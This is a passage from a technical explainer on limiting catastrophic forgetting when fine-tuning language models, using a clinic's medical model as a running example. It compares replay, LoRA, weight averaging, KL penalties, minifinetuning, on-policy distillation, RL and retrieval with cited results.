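Six such losses could give the clinic more information than the test on general text. For example, a rise in the programming loss alone would show that programming ability was declining. But Sun and colleagues tested the method on pretrained models and during pretraining, not on fine-tuning checkpoints. Like any validation loss, it also uses teacher forcing, so it could miss a model that loops or never stops generating.

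### Judges and small samples

Most tests of generated text rely on a model judge, which can share the faults of the training data. O'Neill and colleagues used IFEval as a second check because their judge wasn't independent of the training data. The clinic could test its judge by inserting a wrong dose or an invented drug into good answers and counting how many of these errors the judge detects.

The number of prompts limits every comparison, whoever does the grading. The middle column below gives the 95% margin of error for one checkpoint with a score near 50%. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two similar checkpoints that answer the same questions, if exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions:

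| Prompts | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

Chang and colleagues could detect the 0.76-point difference only by averaging over many runs. Comparing a single pair of checkpoints on a few hundred prompts would not reveal it. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints helps, but a moderate difference can still remain uncertain. When Shi and Chen gave another model 300 programming problems with both full and shortened context, it solved 30 only with the full context and 17 only with the shortened one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, 4.3 points, about 8% of the time.

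Detecting rare failures also takes large samples. If 1% of answers fall into a loop, a sample of 50 answers has a 61% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance. With five questions, as in the medical post, a fault that affects one answer in five would be missed about a third of the time.

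## What reduces the damage

If the clinic finds that fine-tuning has made its model worse, it can change the training text, limit how far the weights move, add a term to the loss, or train on answers that the model writes itself. It can also leave the weights unchanged and put the medical information in the prompt. Most of these remedies are meant to reduce forgetting, and few help if the example answers are faulty.

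### Mixing in general text

Replay mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the fine-tuning data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It changes the training loss to

loss = L(new text) + λ · L(general text),

where λ sets how much the general text counts. A model that gets worse at general text now pays for it during training. In the Thinking Machines experiment, chat answers made up 30% of the mix and preserved most of the model's instruction following.

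Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Validation loss on the new text fell further when they mixed web text into the second stage. Matching that loss without replay would have taken from 1.09 times (for code) to 1.87 times (for instructions) as much new text.

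They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Replay improved performance at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by 2%. But if a share ρ of the training steps uses general text, a run needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same new text, or 1.43 times as many when ρ is 30%.

A little general text can restore badly damaged output. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) taught GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, 10,000 false facts, such as "Nintendo makes TextEdit". The edit score combines how often the model prefers the new fact, how often it still does when the prompt changes, and how often it leaves related facts unchanged. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, and consistency measures the text's similarity to a reference.

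| Training | Edit score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 622 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.8 | 626 | 31.0 |
| Loss on the new answers only | 54.3 | 564 | 6.1 |
| Also varied prompts | 63.7 | 551 | 4.7 |
| Also unrelated facts | 86.5 | 352 | 5.2 |
| Also Wikipedia text | 84.8 | 609 | 29.2 |

Each change up to the fifth row raised the edit score, but fluency fell sharply. For the last row, Gangadhar and Stratos weighted the loss on random Wikipedia text at 0.1 and the loss on the facts at 0.9. This restored nearly all the fluency and consistency and lowered the edit score by only 1.7 points. They don't report validation loss, and their fluency measure mainly detects repetition, so a high fluency score is little evidence of accuracy.

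The clinic probably can't get its model's original training data, because most developers don't publish it. Marek and colleagues generated a substitute using Llama 3.2 1B Instruct itself. When they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, it wrote passages resembling pretraining data, including a medical abstract, a fairy tale and some Python code. When they instead used text from another model's training data for ordinary replay during the Verilog training, the model forgot more than it did with no replay.

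### Rewriting and cleaning the answers

The clinic can also change the medical examples. Training changes the model less when the examples use wording it was already likely to produce, so the clinic can show the model each question with the doctor's answer, have it rewrite the answer in its own words, and train on the rewritten answers.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested such prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B with a software-tool task. With an expert's example in the prompt, the model's success rate rose from 42% to 100%. Its predictions with the example differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, while those of a model trained on the expert answers differed by 1.26 nats. Training on the rewritten answers gave better results on the task than training on the experts' answers.

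A single set of answers written by the model becomes outdated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the original model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote a new set at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and learned about as much or more. This requires a round of generation per epoch, which takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step.

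Rewriting the doctor's answer won't correct a wrong dose, and the model may add its own errors. The clinic needs to clean faulty examples by hand or with a filter such as Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation. It should clean the validation answers too, or a model that leaves out the faults will have a higher validation loss.

Clean data doesn't prevent forgetting, though. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers for all their SFT runs, but Llama 3.1 8B still lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks after training on general-knowledge questions.

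### Lower learning rates and fewer steps

The simplest way to limit forgetting is to change the weights less. Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish at different learning rates, stopping each at the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting but took longer. Below a certain rate, halving the rate again doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. Adding replay let them train faster, at a high rate, without the forgetting that rate would otherwise cause.

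A low learning rate can also prevent the model from learning enough. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, cutting the rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

Stopping earlier has a similar effect, and the loss on general text at each checkpoint can show when to stop.

### What LoRA does and doesn't protect

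LoRA's addition to each chosen weight matrix W is the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + s · A · B.

The constant s scales the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% as many. LoRA saves a lot of memory, and many practitioners also expect it to limit forgetting.

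That expectation comes in large part from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. With full fine-tuning, the model solved 26.3% of HumanEval problems and scored 54.5% on general tests. With LoRA at a high rank of 256, it solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. On mathematics instructions, the two methods led to similar amounts of learning and forgetting. The study compares benchmark scores, not validation losses.

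Later tests suggest that much of LoRA's advantage came from the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues used the rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested many rates and compared checkpoints from partway through training. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, as measured by validation loss on old and new text. The same held for benchmark scores in Llama 2 7B.

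This result depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Full fine-tuning did best with the same optimizer used in pretraining. With a different one, the model forgot more for the same amount of learning.

Other comparisons are also evidence against LoRA as a safeguard. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned almost the same number of new medical answers with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but forgot more of the medical answers it had learned before (50.4% versus 46.5%). When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematics at one fixed learning rate, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

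Among methods that train few weights, LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, according to *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026). In one of the other three, the selected learning rate was unusually high and LoRA forgot the most. The clinic can use LoRA to save memory, but should still measure forgetting.

### Averaging the weights

Keeping a running average of the weights during training reduces the erratic changes in output that Block and colleagues found between neighbouring checkpoints, though they tested fine-tuned language models only informally. The average requires memory for a second copy of the weights but very little extra computation.

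Averaging the finished model with the original addresses forgetting:

new weights = (1 − a) · original weights + a · fine-tuned weights.

In the earlier example with one weight, fine-tuning moved w from 1 to 3. Setting a to 0.75 brings w back to 2.5. This raises the loss on the new task from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the loss on the old task from 4 to 2.25. The old loss falls by more than the new loss rises because the new loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

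A real network's loss is less regular, so the clinic would have to test several values of *a* on both medical and general prompts, which takes no further training. Abro and Tahir's repair also moves the weights partway back, but more selectively.

### A penalty for changing predictions

A KL penalty limits changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights:

loss = L(new text) + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over general text.

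Here π₀ is the original model and π is the one in training. Suppose a general text continues "The weather is" with "dreadful", which the original model gave a probability of 1%. Ordinary replay would train the model to make "dreadful" more likely. The KL penalty is zero as long as the model's predictions match the original model's, whatever the next word is.

This probably explains why substitute text worked with a penalty but not with ordinary replay. In the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either another model's training data or text generated by Llama itself. The penalty requires an extra pass through the original model for each general text. A strong penalty may also prevent a small model with little spare capacity from learning the new task.

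The penalty's effect depends on which text it covers. RL programs often apply one only to prompts from the new task, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to forgetting in most of their tests. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from several training methods and found that forgetting tracked changes in the model's predictions on other tasks more consistently than changes on the new task. The study tested forgetting on those same other tasks, so a close relationship is expected, but the result still supports applying the penalty to general text.

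KL penalties don't address narrow output, because a model can keep its general predictions and still give every patient the same answer. Losses such as GEM and TOFU are meant to address that problem.

### Minifinetuning

At NVIDIA, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, built the original model's predictions into the training target, which removes the need for general text. Ordinary fine-tuning aims for a probability of 1 on the correct token. Minifinetuning aims only to put the correct token ahead of the original model's first choice by a margin τ, usually 0.25. The target is

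target = (1 − α) · original prediction + α · correct token,

with α = (m − c + τ) / (1 + m − c),

where m is the original probability of the first choice and c that of the correct token.

Suppose the original model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.50 and "paracetamol" 0.20, and the doctor wrote "paracetamol". Then α is 0.42, and the target gives "paracetamol" 0.54 and "ibuprofen" 0.29. The probabilities of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor as that of "ibuprofen", so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the correct token was already the first choice, the target raises its probability by 0.25, up to a maximum of 1.

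Belcak and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using medical, legal and mathematical text. These are the results for OpenELM 1.1B. Each cell gives the percentage fall in validation perplexity on the new domain, then the percentage rise on general text.

| Method | Medical | Legal | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.3 / 0.7 | 16.9 / 0.9 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
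| LoRA | 8.2 / 1.6 | 9.8 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 0.8 |
| Minifinetuning | 8.2 / 0.2 | 13.6 / 0.3 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| Replay | 8.4 / 0.1 | 14.5 / 0.1 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

Minifinetuning reportedly improves the new domain 2 to 10 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning for each unit of general performance lost. Its total improvement in the new domain is smaller, though, and replay does better on both measures in this comparison. Minifinetuning is therefore mainly useful when there is no suitable general text to replay. It needs a second copy of the model and an extra pass for each batch.

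Minifinetuning also resists overfitting. On 500 medical samples, about a million tokens, ordinary fine-tuning left a small model worse at predicting medical text than it was before training. With minifinetuning, the model kept part of its improvement to the end of training.

The general losses in the table are tiny. A 0.9% rise in perplexity is about 0.009 nats per token. The researchers chose checkpoints by perplexity in the new domain and didn't evaluate any generated text, so their results don't show whether readers would notice a difference.

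### On-policy distillation

All the methods so far can leave one problem untouched, which is that the model practises continuing other people's text but has to continue its own. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, with a second model as teacher:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads this answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same preceding text.
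3. A program scores each token as ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

This minimises the reverse KL divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ student(y) · ln(student(y) / teacher(y)),

which averages over what the student writes. Ordinary SFT averages over what the authors of the training data wrote.

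Suppose the student, the clinic's model, has a 2% chance of beginning the name of an invented drug, and the teacher has a 0.01% chance. The token's score is ln(0.0001 / 0.02), or −5.3, so training makes the mistake less likely. If the student makes the mistake anyway, the teacher also scores the words that follow, so the student is trained to continue from the kind of flawed openings it produces when it answers patients. Validation loss on doctors' answers can't measure this benefit.

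The method needs much less computing than RL. Thinking Machines cites Qwen3 results in which it raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while RL took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%. Training can also reuse the same prompt many times, because the student writes a new answer each time. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 of the student's own answers to a single mathematics problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME.

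Distillation can't easily teach a fact that never appears in the student's answers, because it scores only the tokens in those answers. SFT can introduce the facts first, and distillation from the original model can then restore behaviour such as instruction following. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's developers use an earlier checkpoint as the teacher to recover abilities that declined during successive rounds of RL.

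### The choice of teacher

Training on the student's own answers doesn't prevent forgetting if the teacher is unsuitable. Xu and colleagues trained five pretrained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and seven general ones. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage-point change in the average score on each group of benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B: maths / general | Qwen3-8B: maths / general |
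|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 / −4.5 | +16.0 / −2.8 |
| RL | +6.5 / +0.2 | +14.1 / +0.8 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | +2.2 / −2.7 | +13.0 / −4.1 |
| Distillation from the RL model | +6.2 / −0.2 | +14.2 / +0.8 |
| Distillation from a 14B pretrained model | −0.8 / −1.3 | +0.2 / −1.1 |

The students largely forgot what their teachers had forgotten. The larger pretrained teacher barely improved the student's mathematics and still lowered its general scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that this teacher's predictions differ from the student's on many subjects, so learning to copy them changes the student's predictions on much more than mathematics.

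If no suitable teacher exists, the model can serve as its own. Shenfeld and colleagues gave one copy of the model an expert's answer in its prompt, then used that copy to score the answers of a second copy, which was being trained and saw only the question. They tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, using medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5% and made the answers much shorter.

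This method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model can use an example. On science questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text...", a phrase it picked up from the teacher, even though it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this.

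Two studies from July 2026 found more serious failures. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with teachers that could see full solutions to mathematics problems. All five became less accurate on competition problems. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Distilling from a larger teacher that couldn't see the solutions instead raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but when the larger teacher could see them, accuracy fell to 35.0%.

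A teacher model that is given the solution can answer without reconsidering, so it gave low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student models learned to check their work less. The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed to write long answers, and it was milder when the teacher was given only the final answer.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With self-distillation, mathematics accuracy rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end of the last. Tool-use accuracy ended at 9.9%, below the original 48.9%. With GRPO, a form of RL, the model learned less at first but finished above its starting point in every area.

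The outcome was worse still when the teacher's weights were a running average that moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, and the model collapsed after the third task. The researchers believe that this copied the student's faults into the teacher, which then reinforced them. In separate runs on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average test score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

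### Reinforcement learning

RL also trains on the model's own answers, but it uses one reward for the whole answer instead of a score for each token. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles by 60.4 points without lowering its average on other tasks. SFT raised accuracy on the puzzles by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. On instruction following, SFT gained 25.2 points and GRPO gained 18.4, but SFT lost 27.8 points on other tasks while GRPO lost 3.4.

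Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's current answers. Models trained with a simpler RL method, without GRPO's way of comparing answers, learned less but also forgot little. Models can still forget under RL, as Luo, Wang and colleagues found when they trained models on several new tasks in sequence.

RL is a poor way to teach facts. If a new drug wasn't in the training data of the clinic's model, the model will almost never name it, so there is rarely a correct answer to reward. A reward also carries little information, since it doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong. GRPO raised Llama's score on general-knowledge questions by 14.6 points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and the model may only have got better at using facts it had already learned.

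RL also needs a reliable reward. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, but checking a medical answer takes a doctor or a model judge, and training will reinforce bad answers that the judge mistakenly rewards. For the clinic, RL is therefore better suited to teaching behaviour that a program can check, such as keeping to a length limit, than to teaching new medical knowledge.

### Putting the documents in the prompt

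If the clinic mainly wants answers based on its own documents, it may not need fine-tuning. A search program can find the relevant document for each question and put it in the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't lose abilities it already has.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared this with training Qwen 2.5 7B on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. They tested it with some questions directly about the articles and others that required it to use the facts indirectly.

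| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows the best case, because the researchers always supplied the correct article. A real search program will sometimes find the wrong one or nothing. Longer prompts also make every answer slower and more expensive, and an error in the article can still reach the patient.

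Supplying documents is enough, without fine-tuning, when the model already writes acceptable answers and lacks only the information. This is especially useful for facts that change, such as opening hours or dosage guidelines, because a clinic can update a document without retraining the model. If the problem is tone or layout, written instructions and a few example answers in the prompt may solve it.

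Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile when the model still fails when given the right document and clear instructions, or when the prompts are too long to be practical. The clinic can find out by testing the original model on a few hundred real questions with the correct documents supplied. The results also give it a baseline for judging any fine-tuned model.
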